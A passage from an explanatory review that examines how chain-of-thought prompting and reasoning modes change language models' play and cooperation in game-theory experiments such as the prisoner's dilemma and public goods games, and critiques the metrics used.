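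Adding three examples of good reasoning reversed the pattern. The model then failed to match its partner in only about 6% of rounds of battle of the sexes, but its regret in the prisoner's dilemma tripled. Defecting is always the best reply to a fixed partner in that game, so all regret there comes from cooperating. A model that always cooperated would lose 2 points a round against a cooperator and 5 against a defector, or 3.5 on average. A regret of 2.773 therefore corresponds to cooperating in about 79% of rounds. Riemer and colleagues wrote separate examples for each game, and those for the prisoner's dilemma may have encouraged cooperation. These examples lowered regret against tit-for-tat, which rewards cooperation, for all three models tested.

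The confidence intervals roughly indicate how steady the play was. In rock-paper-scissors, the interval for CoT is a seventh as wide as the one for direct prompting, which is too large a difference to be due to the number of games. But the games involved different partners as well as repeated runs. A model that favors one action does well against one fixed partner and badly against another, so CoT may have narrowed the spread by reducing that bias.

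In the prisoner's dilemma, the worked examples had the opposite effect. An interval of ±0.73 from 30 or more games implies a standard deviation of at least about 2 points. If the model had cooperated equally often in every game, differences between partners could have produced a standard deviation of no more than 1.5 points. Its play must therefore also have varied between runs with the same partner, unless it cooperated much more with defectors than with cooperators.

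Predict-then-act prompting reduced Llama's regret in rock-paper-scissors and the prisoner's dilemma, but not in battle of the sexes, the game in which it had helped GPT-4. Mistral Large 2, a larger model, had slightly lower regret with this prompting in all three games (for example, 1.724 instead of 1.955 in battle of the sexes).

Whether CoT helps also depends on what counts as direct prompting. Riemer and colleagues tested two forms of direct prompting with Mixtral 8x7B. When the model wrote out its answer in a set format, its regret in the prisoner's dilemma was 2.365, and CoT cut this to 0.955. When the researchers instead took the move directly from the model's token probabilities, regret was 0.949 without CoT. In the other two games, CoT also did better than the written answer but not the token probabilities.

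### Why a correct prediction may not help

In battle of the sexes, Llama 3 70B's predictions were right 88.9% of the time when the researchers took them from token probabilities and 85.1% of the time when the model wrote them out. Yet regret was more than twice as high with the token-probability predictions. Always choosing the best reply to them would have given a regret of 0.795 instead of 3.437. A player who always chose its own favorite would have an average regret of 3.5, losing nothing against one fixed partner and 7 points a round against the other. The model may therefore have kept choosing its favorite even with a prediction in the prompt, as GPT-4 did without one.

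(Riemer and colleagues also calculate the regret from best replies to these predictions in the prisoner's dilemma, as 0.394. It should be zero, because defecting is the best reply whatever the model predicts.)

Even when the prompt stated the partner's true next move, the model lost more points than the simple learning program, which has to discover the payoffs by trial and error. Telling the model to maximize its points helped, especially in battle of the sexes, but the model still did worse than the program.

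Riemer and colleagues attribute the model's errors to the difficulty of reasoning over a long record of moves. In the prisoner's dilemma, removing the record cut regret from 0.767 to 0.206, which fits this explanation, although removing the payoffs instead helped almost as much. But in rock-paper-scissors, removing the record raised regret from 0.153 to 1.275. Without the record, the model had only the partner's true next move and the rules, with neutral letters for the three actions, and it did worse than random choice. It evidently struggled to find the best reply in the rules, and the record may have helped by showing which of its past moves had won.

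Self-consistency suits predictions better than moves, because a prediction has a right answer for majority voting to find, but even perfect predictions might have helped Llama little. When the prompt stated the opponent's true move, Llama's regret was 0.238 in rock-paper-scissors and 1.343 in battle of the sexes, close to the 0.256 and 1.613 it achieved with its own written predictions. In the prisoner's dilemma, its regret was higher with the true move, possibly because the predict-then-act prompt asked which option was "best to choose for you" and the other prompt only asked for a choice.

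Reasoning can also improve a model's moves while making its predictions worse. Llama correctly predicted the moves of a fixed rock-paper-scissors partner 39.3% of the time when it reasoned step by step, compared with 72.4% when it answered directly. It still played better with CoT than without it, so testing only its predictions would have wrongly suggested that CoT hurt its play.

### Partners who react

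Riemer and colleagues also used partners that respond to the model's previous move. In the prisoner's dilemma, the partner played tit-for-tat. In battle of the sexes, it copied the model's last choice, so the model's best policy was to choose its preferred option every time. GPT-4 lost points by doing this against an alternating partner.

Against this copying partner, CoT lowered Mistral Large 2's regret from 2.167 to 0.223 but raised Llama's from 1.377 to 4.468 and Mixtral's from 1.484 to 4.654. Predict-then-act prompting slightly lowered regret for Mistral and Mixtral but raised Llama's to 2.448. Against tit-for-tat, Llama's regret was about 2.8 with direct prompting, CoT and predict-then-act alike. Constant defection would give a regret of almost 3 points a round, so none of these prompts led to much sustained cooperation.

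The researchers also tested DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-32B, a smaller model trained on the output of the reasoning model DeepSeek R1. Against fixed partners, its regret was 0.074 in rock-paper-scissors, 0.126 in battle of the sexes and 0.121 in the prisoner's dilemma, about as good as the simple learning program's. Its predictions in rock-paper-scissors were right only 63.7% of the time, so its good play did not depend on stating a correct prediction. This model saw the actions' usual names, such as "Rock", while Llama saw neutral letters, so training may not explain all of the difference between them.

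The model's results against reactive partners were mixed. It played almost perfectly against the copying partner, with a regret of 0.045, compared with 0.468 for the learning program. In rock-paper-scissors, it faced a partner that always played the move that beats the model's previous move, and its regret was 0.906, hardly better than random choice.

Riemer and colleagues report a regret of 4.789 against tit-for-tat, which is higher than their payoffs allow. Sustained cooperation earns about 8 points a round, and a player cannot average much below 5 over 100 rounds, so the maximum regret is about 3 points a round. The exact figure is therefore unusable, but poor play would not be surprising, since the 14-billion-parameter version of the same model also moved away from cooperation with tit-for-tat as it reasoned.

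### Guessing a strategy and computing the reply

Predicting one move ahead has a built-in limit in the prisoner's dilemma, where cooperation pays only through the opponent's later responses. (GPT-4's slightly higher rate of joint cooperation with people suggests that it was not strictly choosing the best reply to its predictions.)

Kang turns the idea of a player who replies to a single guess about the opponent's strategy into a working method, posterior-sampling best response. "Posterior" refers to the player's beliefs after seeing the moves so far. In each round, the procedure works as follows:

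1. The prompt gives the language model the rules, the record of moves and a menu of strategies with short descriptions.
2. The model weighs how well each strategy fits the record and names one, choosing likelier strategies more often.
3. Ordinary software simulates future rounds between that strategy and each strategy the player could adopt.
4. The software picks the player's strategy with the highest simulated payoff and plays its next move.

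Kang proves that if every player uses this method, play will, with probability 1, eventually come as close as desired to a Nash equilibrium of the rest of the repeated game. The theorem applies to games that could continue forever and in which everyone sees all past moves. It excludes games such as rock-paper-scissors, which have no equilibrium in single actions. Each player must consider a finite set of possible opponent strategies that includes the one the opponent really follows. The observed moves must gradually rule out the others, except any that would make no difference to the player's future payoffs. The players must also carry out the plans they select.

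The condition about the menu is demanding because the opponent is learning too. The menu must contain the opponent's complete rule for responding to any record of moves, including how it revises its own guesses. The theorem also does not determine how long the players will take to reach an equilibrium or which one they will reach, and permanent mutual defection would satisfy it.

Kang tested the method with Qwen 3.5 27B, an open-weight model from 2026, in self-play. Each game lasted at least 200 rounds and then had a 75% chance of continuing after each round. Kang ran each setting 20 times. The games were battle of the sexes, the prisoner's dilemma and three based on economic problems. In the promotion game, two firms choose between regular prices, discounts and a price war. In the Samaritan's dilemma, a helper decides whether to support someone who can work or shirk. In the lemons game,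 a buyer decides whether to buy from a seller who may offer low quality.

The first experiment measured how often play in rounds 190 to 200 matched either a single-round equilibrium or a cooperative equilibrium of the repeated game. Predict-then-act and Kang's method scored 100% in all five games. Direct prompting scored 0% in the lemons game and 100% in the other four. Predicting the seller's choice may help in the lemons game because the buyer should refuse only if it expects low quality.

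In the second experiment, the prompt described one cooperative pattern for each game and told the model to expect its opponent to follow it. In the prisoner's dilemma, the pattern was to cooperate, defect for three rounds if exploited, and then cooperate again. A third experiment kept these descriptions but hid the game's payoffs. Each player saw only its own past payoffs, with random noise added. The table shows how often play in rounds 190 to 200 matched the cooperative pattern.

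| Game | Direct, payoffs known | Predict-then-act, payoffs known | Kang's method, payoffs known | Direct, payoffs hidden | Predict-then-act, payoffs hidden | Kang's method, payoffs hidden |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Battle of the sexes | 0% | 0% | 100% | 0% | 0% | 78.6% |
| Prisoner's dilemma | 0% | 0% | 99.5% | 0% | 15.0% | 72.7% |
| Promotion game | 0% | 0% | 100% | 0% | 3.6% | 75.9% |
| Samaritan's dilemma | 0% | 0% | 99.5% | 5.0% | 4.5% | 79.1% |
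| Lemons game | 0% | 0% | 100% | 10.0% | 5.0% | 75.0% |

In the prisoner's dilemma, players who match the pattern each earn 3 points a round, while players who both defect earn nothing. A low score is less informative in battle of the sexes, where players could coordinate in every round and still score 0% because they chose a different option from the pattern's.

Kang reports averages over the 20 runs but not how much the runs differed. Each percentage covers 220 rounds, 11 from each run. The 99.5% for the prisoner's dilemma means that only one round departed from the pattern, so those runs were almost identical at the end. The 15.0% for predict-then-act with hidden payoffs equals 33 rounds, which could come from three runs with joint cooperation in all 11 rounds and 17 runs with none. Other combinations are possible, but this one would mean a large run-to-run variance that the average doesn't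 show.

### How much the outside computation contributes

The large advantage of Kang's method does not show that a better prompt makes Qwen a better strategist. With predict-then-act prompting, Qwen predicts the opponent's move and chooses its own, whereas with Kang's method it only names a strategy and does not choose a move. All the players received the same descriptions of strategies, but only Kang's method included a program that looked ahead and compared payoffs.

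That program could account for the whole gain when the payoffs are known. In the prisoner's dilemma, the prompt already tells Qwen which strategy to expect, so Qwen only has to repeat the strategy's name. The program then compares the player's options. Four rounds of cooperation earn 12 points, while a defection followed by three rounds of punishment earns at most 5, so any program that simulates four rounds would choose to cooperate. A program that assumed the suggested strategy, without using a language model, should do about as well.

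When payoffs are hidden, Kang's method relies even more on formulas. It updates the probability of each possible payoff table using the standard formula for normally distributed noise, then samples one table for the simulation. The list of possible tables is built around the true payoffs and includes them.

Kang also switched off Qwen's built-in reasoning for direct prompting and added the other methods to that baseline, so the experiment does not show whether Qwen could work out the value of cooperation by itself if it were allowed to reason.

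Two further conditions would measure the contributions of the simulation and Qwen's guess separately. One would give Qwen the strategy it has named and let it choose the move, which would isolate the value of the simulation. The other would keep the simulation but replace Qwen's guess with a simple statistical one. Kang's software already includes such a method as a backup for failed model calls.

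## Comparisons across many models and games

CoT can help a model in one game and harm it in another, so results for a few models do not show which kinds of model benefit. Two larger comparisons reached nearly opposite conclusions about this. An early benchmark concluded that CoT helps strong models and misleads weaker ones, while a later comparison of 22 models found that it mainly helps where reasoning is weak. Both conclusions depend heavily on how the researchers scored play.

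### An early benchmark that included self-consistency

In *GTBENCH*, Duan, Zhang and colleagues (2024) had language models play ten games against each other, random players and conventional game-playing programs. They compared direct prompting, CoT and SC over five CoT answers, with 50 matches per pairing and a temperature of 0.2. The strongest model they tested was GPT-4, so the results are now mainly of historical interest.

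Only one of the ten games, the prisoner's dilemma, is a repeated matrix game. In tic-tac-toe, Connect Four, Breakthrough and Nim, players benefit from searching through future positions, and the other five games involve dice, cards, sealed bids or bargaining. CoT can fail in such games for reasons that hardly matter in a 2×2 table. When Duan and colleagues read GPT-4's reasoning, they found that its most common error was to form a sensible plan and then choose a move that did not carry it out.

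The main score is the difference between the two players' totals divided by the sum of those totals. It ranges from −1 to 1, with 0 meaning the players did equally well. When the opponent was GPT-3.5 with direct prompting, CoT left GPT-4's average over the ten games unchanged at 0.13, raised Llama 3 70B's from 0.04 to 0.07 and lowered CodeLlama 34B's from −0.01 to −0.09. Chance could produce changes of this size. In an evenly matched game with a winner and a loser, the score over 50 matches has a standard error of about 0.14, so the difference between two ten-game averages has a standard error of about 0.06.

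GTBench's results page lists the prisoner's dilemma separately and includes self-consistency results for four models. GPT-3.5 with direct prompting scores 0 because it plays against itself.

| Model | Ten games: direct | CoT | SC | Prisoner's dilemma: direct | CoT | SC |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | 0.129 | 0.126 | not listed | 0.004 | −0.160 | not listed |
| GPT-3.5 | 0 | 0.023 | −0.002 | 0 | 0.126 | −0.155 |
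| CodeLlama 34B | −0.008 | −0.088 | −0.128 | 0.600 | 0.032 | 0.008 |
| Llama 2 70B | −0.205 | −0.089 | −0.064 | −0.712 | 0.324 | 0.296 |
| Mistral 7B Orca | −0.311 | −0.113 | −0.130 | −0.182 | 0.055 | 0.013 |

In the prisoner's dilemma, SC scored below CoT for all four models, though for three of them the gap was only 0.02 to 0.04. Voting had little effect because the temperature was low. A model that chooses an action 75% of the time at temperature 1 would choose it 99.6% of the time at 0.2, so five samples would almost always agree. Voting would make much difference only in close decisions. An action chosen 60% of the time at temperature 1 would be chosen 88% of the time at 0.2, and a vote of five samples would raise that to 99%.

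GPT-3.5's drop from 0.126 to −0.155 is therefore surprisingly large. A few changed moves could have altered the rest of some matches, or the results of the 50 matches may have differed by chance. The results page gives no measure of spread between matches, so it is impossible to tell which explanation is right.

A higher temperature would have left more errors for voting to correct, but it would also have weakened play. In a separate test with direct prompting, GPT-3.5 at temperature 0.8 scored −0.34 against GPT-3.5 at 0.2 in the games without chance, and 0.02 in the games with chance.

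In the prisoner's dilemma, the score also doesn't distinguish mutual cooperation from mutual defection, since two players who always cooperate get 0 and so do two who always defect. A player scores above 0 only by earning more than its partner, which requires defecting while the partner cooperates. CodeLlama's 0.600 is consistent with this, since Duan and colleagues found that it defected much more often than GPT-4. With CoT it stopped outscoring GPT-3.5, but its own earnings may have risen or fallen.

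The prisoner's dilemma alone accounts for about 70% of the harm that CoT appeared to do to CodeLlama. Over the other nine games, CodeLlama's average fell only from −0.076 to −0.101. The prisoner's dilemma also produced about 90% of Llama 2's gain, and without it Llama 2's average barely changed.

A second measure in the benchmark, regret, penalizes cooperation directly. Duan and colleagues add 2 to a player's regret for each round of mutual cooperation and 1 for each round in which it cooperates and its partner defects. Cooperating with a cooperator therefore counts as the bigger mistake, although under the prison terms in the prompt, cooperating adds one year to the player's sentence in either case. Their examples of errors include a player who stays silent after a round of mutual silence, which they call overconfidence.

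### Estimates of reasoning depth

Economists often describe strategic reasoning in levels. In one game, several people each pick a number from 0 to 100, and the one closest to two-thirds of the average wins. A level-0 player picks at random, which gives an average of 50. A level-1 player expects this and picks 33, a level-2 player expects 33 and picks 22, and repeating this reasoning indefinitely leads to 0, the equilibrium.

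In *Large Language Model Strategic Reasoning Evaluation through Behavioral Game Theory*, Jia, Yuan and colleagues (2025) applied this idea to 22 models in 13 one-shot games. Each model played each game 30 times at temperature 1. The researchers looked for the imaginary population of players at various levels whose choices would best match the model's. They measured reasoning depth as the average level in that population, τ. The fit also includes a second number for how strongly choices respond to payoffs.

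They tested CoT on 13 of the models. The table gives τ without and with CoT for five models in the basic version of three game types.

| Model | Competitive game | Cooperation game | Mixed-motive game |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3 Opus | 1.13 → 4.26 | 3.39 → 0.27 | 1.33 → 1.18 |
| GPT-4o | 1.54 → 0.51 | 0.60 → 0.87 | 1.67 → 1.41 |
| DeepSeek V3 | 0.14 → 1.18 | 0.18 → 3.27 | 1.40 → 2.82 |
| Llama 3.1 405B | 0.99 → 0.31 | 0.38 → 0.36 | 1.37 → 0.15 |
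| QwQ 32B | 3.60 → 3.21 | 2.40 → 3.55 | 2.56 → 3.35 |

Jia and colleagues conclude that CoT supports models whose reasoning is limited and can distract those that already reason well. Their tables appear to support this. τ rose with CoT in 49 of the 65 cases where it started below 1, but in only 32 of the 101 where it started at 1 or above.

But the same pattern would appear if CoT did nothing. An estimate from 30 plays is noisy, and an unusually low one will tend to be higher the next time even with the same prompt. Ranking the models by their average τ over all 13 games is a better check because the average is less noisy. By that ranking, CoT raised τ in 47% of cases for the top six models and in 50% for the other seven. The tables therefore offer little support for the idea that CoT mainly helps weak models.

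A low τ is also ambiguous because it can reflect either consistent cooperation or random play. In a prisoner's dilemma, Jia and colleagues' example of a mixed-motive game, level-0 players choose at random and all higher-level players prefer to defect, so the imaginary population never cooperates more than half the time. A model that always cooperates therefore gets a τ near 0, the same as one that chooses at random. OpenAI's reasoning model o1 scored 4.74 in the basic competitive game but only 0.14 in the basic mixed-motive game, where it may have been cooperating rather than failing to reason.

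Games like the stag hunt have a similar problem. Players at level 1 and above choose the action with the highest expected payoff against a random opponent, so a model that moves to the other equilibrium will seem to have lost its ability to reason. Claude 3 Opus's fall from 3.39 to 0.27 in the cooperation game could be such a switch.

### Models trained or set to think

Reasoning models have a clearer advantage in depth. Kader and Lee (2025), in *The Emergence of Strategic Reasoning of Large Language Models*, collected 100 independent answers per model in three games, including the one about two-thirds of the average. In that game, the three reasoning models averaged at least one to two levels deeper than the three standard models. Kader and Lee attribute this to training in step-by-step reasoning, which is distinct from a CoT prompt. But the models they pair also differ in age, such as Claude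 3.5 Sonnet and a thinking version of Claude 4 Sonnet, so other improvements could explain part of the gap.

*Large language models converge on competitive rationality but diverge on cooperation* includes two cleaner comparisons among its 25 models, each of the same model with its thinking mode off and on. A third pair consists of DeepSeek V3 and the separately trained reasoning model DeepSeek R1. Strategic depth was higher with thinking in all three pairs. Models score higher on this measure when they play closer to equilibrium in number-guessing games and in the centipede game, where players take turns to end the game or let it continue. In the centipede game, the equilibrium is to end the game at once, though both players would usually earn more by continuing for a while.

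Cooperation did not change in the same way. The table shows the average cooperation rate over ten cooperation games, and how often each model cooperated after its partner had cooperated or defected in the previous round.

| Model, without → with thinking | Cooperation rate | After cooperation | After defection |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 39.8% → 39.3% | 68.5% → 67.9% | 5.1% → 3.7% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 28.5% → 26.5% | 54.0% → 50.1% | 11.1% → 6.6% |
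| DeepSeek V3 → R1 | 31.0% → 36.6% | 54.8% → 50.7% | 8.8% → 22.8% |

The changes for Claude and Gemini are within the margin of error, about 3 points either way for each rate. Only the DeepSeek pair clearly differs, and R1's higher cooperation rate came entirely from cooperating more after a defection. R1 was slightly less likely than V3 to return cooperation, so it distinguished less between partners that cooperated and partners that defected.

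The study argues that each developer's training shapes how cooperative its models are. Across all 25 models, cooperation ranged from 1.5% for GPT-5 Nano to 71.5% for Claude Opus 4.6, while depth varied much less. On this view, a thinking mode helps a model work out the consequences of a move but does not determine how much weight the model gives to mutual benefit. That would explain why turning it on changed little for Claude and Gemini, while switching to a model with different training changed more. The experiment cannot confirm this explanation because it did not vary the training.

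The models without thinking probably also did some reasoning. The prompt allowed it, and about two-thirds of all decisions in the study included at least 30 characters of visible text. As with other supposedly direct conditions, the comparison may therefore understate the effect of reasoning.

### When missing answers become moves

Reasoning prompts make answers longer, which can cause errors that direct prompting largely avoids. Pechon-Elkins and Chun (2026), in *Auditing Game-Theoretic Measures of Strategic Reasoning in LLMs*, found such errors in their earlier benchmark of seven models. They had limited each response to 1,024 tokens. Some models used all of them on hidden reasoning and returned nothing, and the software silently filled in a move.

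In the 15-round prisoner's dilemma, empty answers were recorded as defections. The reasoning model Kimi K2 Thinking returned an empty answer in 78% of its turns, and the first version of the paper attributed "strategic defection timing" to it. Cooperation across all the models also appeared to fall to 76% late in the game, but excluding empty answers, it stayed between 89% and 95% throughout.

Other games had different default moves. In a sealed-bid auction, the software entered the equilibrium bid when a model failed to answer, so the model seemed to play perfectly. Default moves also changed the ratings of other models. Forced defections lowered those ratings by 116 to 144 points in the prisoner's dilemma, while easy wins over a model whose moves were defaults raised them by 43 to 176 points in a bluffing game.

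In that bluffing game, each player receives a secret number from 1 to 6 and announces a number at least as high, which the opponent can challenge. The first version gave an equilibrium bluffing rate of 34% for players holding 1, 2 or 3, and reported that the models approached it. Pechon-Elkins and Chun later solved the game exactly and found an equilibrium in which players with a 1 or 2 always bluff and the rest never do, so the correct rate for players holding 1, 2 or 3 is two-thirds. The models' real answers ended at a bluffing rate of about 52%. The recorded rate had fallen to 34% largely because the default move never bluffed, and it matched the incorrect equilibrium by coincidence.

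Missing answers can distort the measured effect of CoT. Suppose a model cooperates 90% of the time with or without CoT, but 20% of its CoT answers run out of tokens. If the software records these as defections, cooperation appears to fall to 72%. The same error can hide a real effect. If CoT raised cooperation from 70% to 90%, the recorded rate would again be 72%, an apparent gain of only two percentage points.

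Voting makes such faults harder to recognize. If missing answers count as votes to defect, a vote of five raises the recorded cooperation rate from 72% to 86%, so SC seems to make CoT more cooperative when it is only compensating for missing answers. With 78% of answers missing, as for Kimi K2, recorded cooperation could be at most 22%, and a vote of five would reduce that to 7%, making the model appear to defect consistently and deliberately.

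Removing the false moves afterwards does not fully correct the results of a repeated game, because the partner has already responded to them. If 1% of a player's moves are false defections, about 15% of its 16-round games contain at least one, and in those games a partner playing grim trigger would defect in every later round.

Discarding whole games avoids this but can create another bias. Duan and colleagues counted only matches in which every move was legal. In the board game Breakthrough, CodeLlama completed 89% of its matches with direct prompting but only 58% with CoT. Its published scores are −0.80 with direct prompting and −0.76 with CoT, a small improvement. If every incomplete match counted as a loss for CodeLlama, the scores would be about −0.82 and −0.86, and CoT would look slightly harmful.

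The 25-model study gave its thinking models up to 16,384 tokens and reports unreadable answers in fewer than 1% of cases, so missing answers are unlikely to explain its results. However, the equilibrium it uses for one game is questionable. In that game, two players each request $11 to $20, and in practice the lower request wins. The study gives $15 each as the equilibrium, but a player could undercut a rival's $15 by asking for $14. The only stable pair of requests is $11 each. The error may not affect the thinking comparison, since the study attributes the gain in depth to other games.

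### Weak models, strong models and the standard of success

The same prisoner's dilemma would be graded very differently across the comparisons, as the table shows for two simple cases. The points come from the payoffs used earlier.

| Standard | Both always cooperate | Both always defect |
|---|---|---|
| Relative score (Duan and colleagues) | 0 | 0 |
| Regret per round, where lower is better (Duan and colleagues) | 2 | 0 |
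| Reasoning depth (Jia and colleagues) | near 0 | near the maximum |
| Cooperation rate | 100% | 0% |
| Points per round | 4 | 2 |

A prompt that made two cooperating players defect would leave their relative score unchanged, improve regret and depth, and halve their points. Papers that use different measures can therefore disagree about which models CoT helps, even when the models behave identically.

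Duan and colleagues' own results only weakly support their claim that CoT helps strong models more. GPT-4, the strongest model they tested, gained nothing on average. Mistral 7B Orca and Llama 2 70B, the two weakest models with direct prompting, gained the most against GPT-3.5. The paper's case rests partly on Llama 2's results against GPT-4, where CoT lowered its average from −0.10 to −0.23, so the effect of CoT on Llama 2 depended on the opponent.

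The gain for GPT-3.5 also depended on the wording of the prompt. Its average rose by 0.02 with the main CoT prompt, but the five other versions Duan and colleagues tried, such as "First, provide your thoughts", all did worse than direct prompting.

The opposite pattern, that CoT helps weaker models more, largely disappears when the models in Jia and colleagues' tables are ranked by average depth. The game seems to matter more than the model's general strength. Claude 3 Opus improved greatly in one type of game and declined greatly in another, much as Riemer and colleagues found with Llama 3 70B. Thinking modes and reasoning training did raise depth consistently, mostly in games where a player must reason through several steps about what others will do.

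A fair test of either rule would rank the models on one set of games and measure the effect of CoT on a different set. It would also repeat the direct condition to show how much the scores vary when the prompt stays the same.

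## Experiments in which reasoning lowers cooperation

CoT has no consistent effect across games, but several research groups have found that models which reason more cooperate less in social dilemmas, where individual and joint interests conflict. Examples include the prisoner's dilemma, which has two players, and the public goods game, which extends it to larger groups.

In a simple version, four players receive 100 points each and decide at the same time whether to keep them or contribute them to a shared pool. The experimenter doubles the pool and divides it equally among all four, including those who contributed nothing. Each contribution of 100 points becomes 200 and returns 50 to every player, so the contributor loses 50 points and each of the others gains 50.

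| Other players who contribute | Points for contributing | Points for keeping |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 50 | 100 |
| 1 | 100 | 150 |
| 2 | 150 | 200 |
| 3 | 200 | 250 |

Keeping the points always earns a player 50 more than contributing them, so in the only equilibrium nobody contributes. Each player then has 100 points, half of what each would have if all four contributed.

### Adding reasoning steps to GPT-4o

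Li and Shirado (2025), in *Spontaneous Giving and Calculated Greed in Language Models*, had GPT-4o play a single round of this game. Their prompt called the choices Option A and Option B, set no goal and described everything else, including future interaction, as uncertain. When GPT-4o decided in a single step, it contributed in 96 of 100 trials. For CoT, it had to list a fixed number of reasoning steps before its conclusion. With five or six steps, contributions fell by about 60%, and they did not recover with longer lists. With 15 steps, GPT-4o contributed in 33 of 100 trials.

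In a second test, the researchers had GPT-4o answer, then told it to reflect on its answer, consider the outcomes and respond again. This cut cooperation by 57.7%. With 100 trials, a change in percentage points would be a whole number, so the figure must be a relative fall, such as from 97 contributions to 41.

Some of the drop in cooperation could come from GPT-4o answering less consistently. It starts at 96%, so almost any change in its answers will lower the rate, including changes prompted by a request to reconsider that sounds like a correction. But random choice would give 50% cooperation, and the CoT rate of 33% is more than three standard errors below that, so CoT evidently shifted GPT-4o toward keeping its points. The reflection result, around 41%, is less clear.

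Li and Shirado did not test SC, but voting would have widened the gap between GPT-4o's contribution rates with and without CoT. If the model had played the majority choice of five samples, its rate would have risen from 96% to 99.9% without CoT and fallen from 33% to 20% with 15 reasoning steps.

In one of the five-step answers, GPT-4o clarified the objective, worked through the consequences of contributing and of keeping its points, and compared them. It then considered the uncertainty and made sure its choice served its self-interest. The prompt had not asked for self-interest, so the model added that goal in its reasoning. Had it aimed for the largest group total, the same arithmetic would have favored contributing, because each contribution adds 100 points to that total.

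### Prompted reasoning and trained reasoning

Li and Shirado also compared ordinary models with reasoning models from the same developers. In their prisoner's dilemma, each player could keep 100 points or give them to the partner, who received double. The table shows how many of 100 one-round trials each model cooperated in.

| Ordinary model → reasoning model | Prisoner's dilemma | Public goods game |
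|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o → o1 | 95 → 16 | 96 → 20 |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash → Gemini 2.0 Flash Thinking | 96 → 3 | 100 → 2 |
| DeepSeek V3 → DeepSeek R1 | 3 → 0 | 23 → 0 |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet → the same with extended thinking | 100 → 96 | 99 → 93 |

Cooperation fell in all eight comparisons, but only the Claude pair compares the same model with reasoning off and on, and its drops were just 4 and 6 points. The models in the other pairs also differ in training, so their larger drops may not come from reasoning itself. In the 25-model study, cooperation also barely changed when thinking was switched on in a Claude and a Gemini model.

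Prompting alone can also lower cooperation. The CoT prompt lowered GPT-4o's contributions by 63 points, nearly as much as replacing it with o1. DeepSeek V3 rarely cooperated even without reasoning. How far reasoning lowers cooperation depends heavily on the model, whether the reasoning comes from a prompt or from training.

### Repeated play in mixed groups

To test repeated play, Li and Shirado formed groups of four from GPT-4o and o1 in every possible proportion and ran each kind of group 100 times for ten rounds. After each round, the players were told what the others had chosen and that they would play again with the same group, but not how many rounds there would be.

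Groups of four GPT-4o players earned 3,932 ± 22 points on average, and groups of four o1 players earned 740 ± 38. These totals match the points a group gains beyond what it would have if every player kept everything. Each contribution adds 100 points to that gain, up to a maximum of 4,000, so GPT-4o must have contributed in about 98% of its decisions and o1 in about 19%.

The margins also give a rare measure of run-to-run variance. They must be standard errors, because totals that change in steps of 100 points cannot have standard deviations this small around those averages. Over 100 runs, the standard deviations are therefore about 220 points for GPT-4o and 380 for o1, or 5.5 and 9.5 percentage points of the cooperation rate. The o1 groups earned less and varied more from run to run. But they did not split into fully cooperative and fully uncooperative runs, which would have produced a standard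 deviation of about 39 percentage points.

In groups with two GPT-4o players and two o1 players, cooperation fell from 57.5% to below 50%. GPT-4o contributed less as the rounds went on, while o1 contributed somewhat more. Within mixed groups, o1 earned more than GPT-4o because it kept its points while others contributed, but groups with more o1 players earned less overall.

### Public goods with optional punishment

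People often sustain cooperation in public goods games by punishing those who contribute nothing. In *Corrupted by Reasoning*, Guzman Piedrahita, Yang and colleagues (2025) gave language models the same opportunity. Seven copies of a model played 15 rounds. In each round, every player received 20 tokens, joined one of two groups and decided how much to contribute to that group's pool. The pool was multiplied by 1.6 and shared equally among the group's members. In one of the groups, members could then spend up to 20 more tokens punishing or rewarding each other. Each token spent on punishment took 3 tokens from the target, and each token spent on a reward gave the target 1. Before any punishments or rewards, each player earned 52 tokens a round if everyone contributed all 20 tokens and 40 if nobody contributed.

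| Model | Average contribution (of 20) | Contributions of 5 or less | Tokens earned per round | Pattern over time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.3 70B | 18.7 | 0% | 46.8 | Increasingly cooperative |
| GPT-4o mini | 14.9 | 0% | 41.4 | Increasingly cooperative |
| DeepSeek V3 | 14.3 | 0% | 45.7 | Increasingly cooperative |
| GPT-4o | 13.7 | 0% | 48.1 | Increasingly cooperative |
| o3-mini, high effort | 12.6 | 30% | 37.0 | Unstable |
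| o3-mini, medium effort | 11.1 | 0% | 41.5 | No change |
| o3-mini, low effort | 9.3 | 7% | 43.7 | No change |
| o1-preview | 9.2 | 51% | 43.5 | Unstable |
| o1-mini | 5.4 | 69% | 39.8 | Increasingly defecting |

The four ordinary models contributed more than any of the reasoning models, and Llama matched the average of 18.3 tokens that people contributed in the experiment on which this design was based. o1-mini's contributions fell to zero over the game. At low and medium effort, o3-mini contributed a fixed amount, such as 10 tokens, whatever happened. The two unstable models swung between contributing and free-riding, but Guzman Piedrahita and colleagues ran each of them only once and the others five times. The results for these two models therefore show instability from round to round but can't be used to measure differences between runs.

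The results for o3-mini, which was tested at three levels of reasoning effort, complicate the paper's main conclusion. As effort increased, contributions rose from 9.3 to 12.6 tokens, but earnings fell from 43.7 to 37.0 tokens a round. Without punishment, contributions of 12.6 tokens would have earned each player about 47.5 tokens, so punishment must have reduced each player's earnings by more than 10 tokens a round at high effort.

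The prompt asked every model to justify its decisions in writing, so the experiment also compares models trained to reason with ordinary models that explained themselves. Llama 3.3 70B gave its reasons each time and still contributed the most. In the prisoner's dilemma games of Lekeas and Stamatopoulos, by contrast, CoT ended most cooperation in older Llama and Qwen models. The difference may be due to the goal, since Lekeas and Stamatopoulos told players to maximize their own payoffs, while Guzman Piedrahita and colleagues deliberately set no goal.

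### Newer models that defect by default

By 2026, many models were defecting whether or not they reasoned. *CoopEval* (Tewolde, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) tested Claude Sonnet 4.5, GPT-5.2, Qwen3 30B, GPT-4o and two versions of Gemini 3 Flash, one with reasoning and one without. The models played a prisoner's dilemma, a three-player public goods game, a traveler's dilemma, in which two sellers each gain by slightly undercutting the other's price, and a trust game, in which an investor decides whether to entrust money to a partner who may keep the proceeds. When they played each game only once, all the models newer than GPT-4o defected almost every time. GPT-4o cooperated about half the time, except in the public goods game, where it cooperated about 20% of the time.

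Tewolde and colleagues then tried four ways of making cooperation worthwhile for self-interested players:

- **Repetition.** The same players meet again with a probability of 80% after each round and see the last three rounds.
- **Reputation.** Players change partners every round and see how each new partner has behaved. A fuller version also shows how that partner's earlier partners had behaved.
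- **Mediation.** Players can hand their decision to a mediator with a published rule, such as cooperating for everyone if all players delegate and defecting otherwise.
- **Contracts.** Players can agree on payments to one another that depend on what each of them does.

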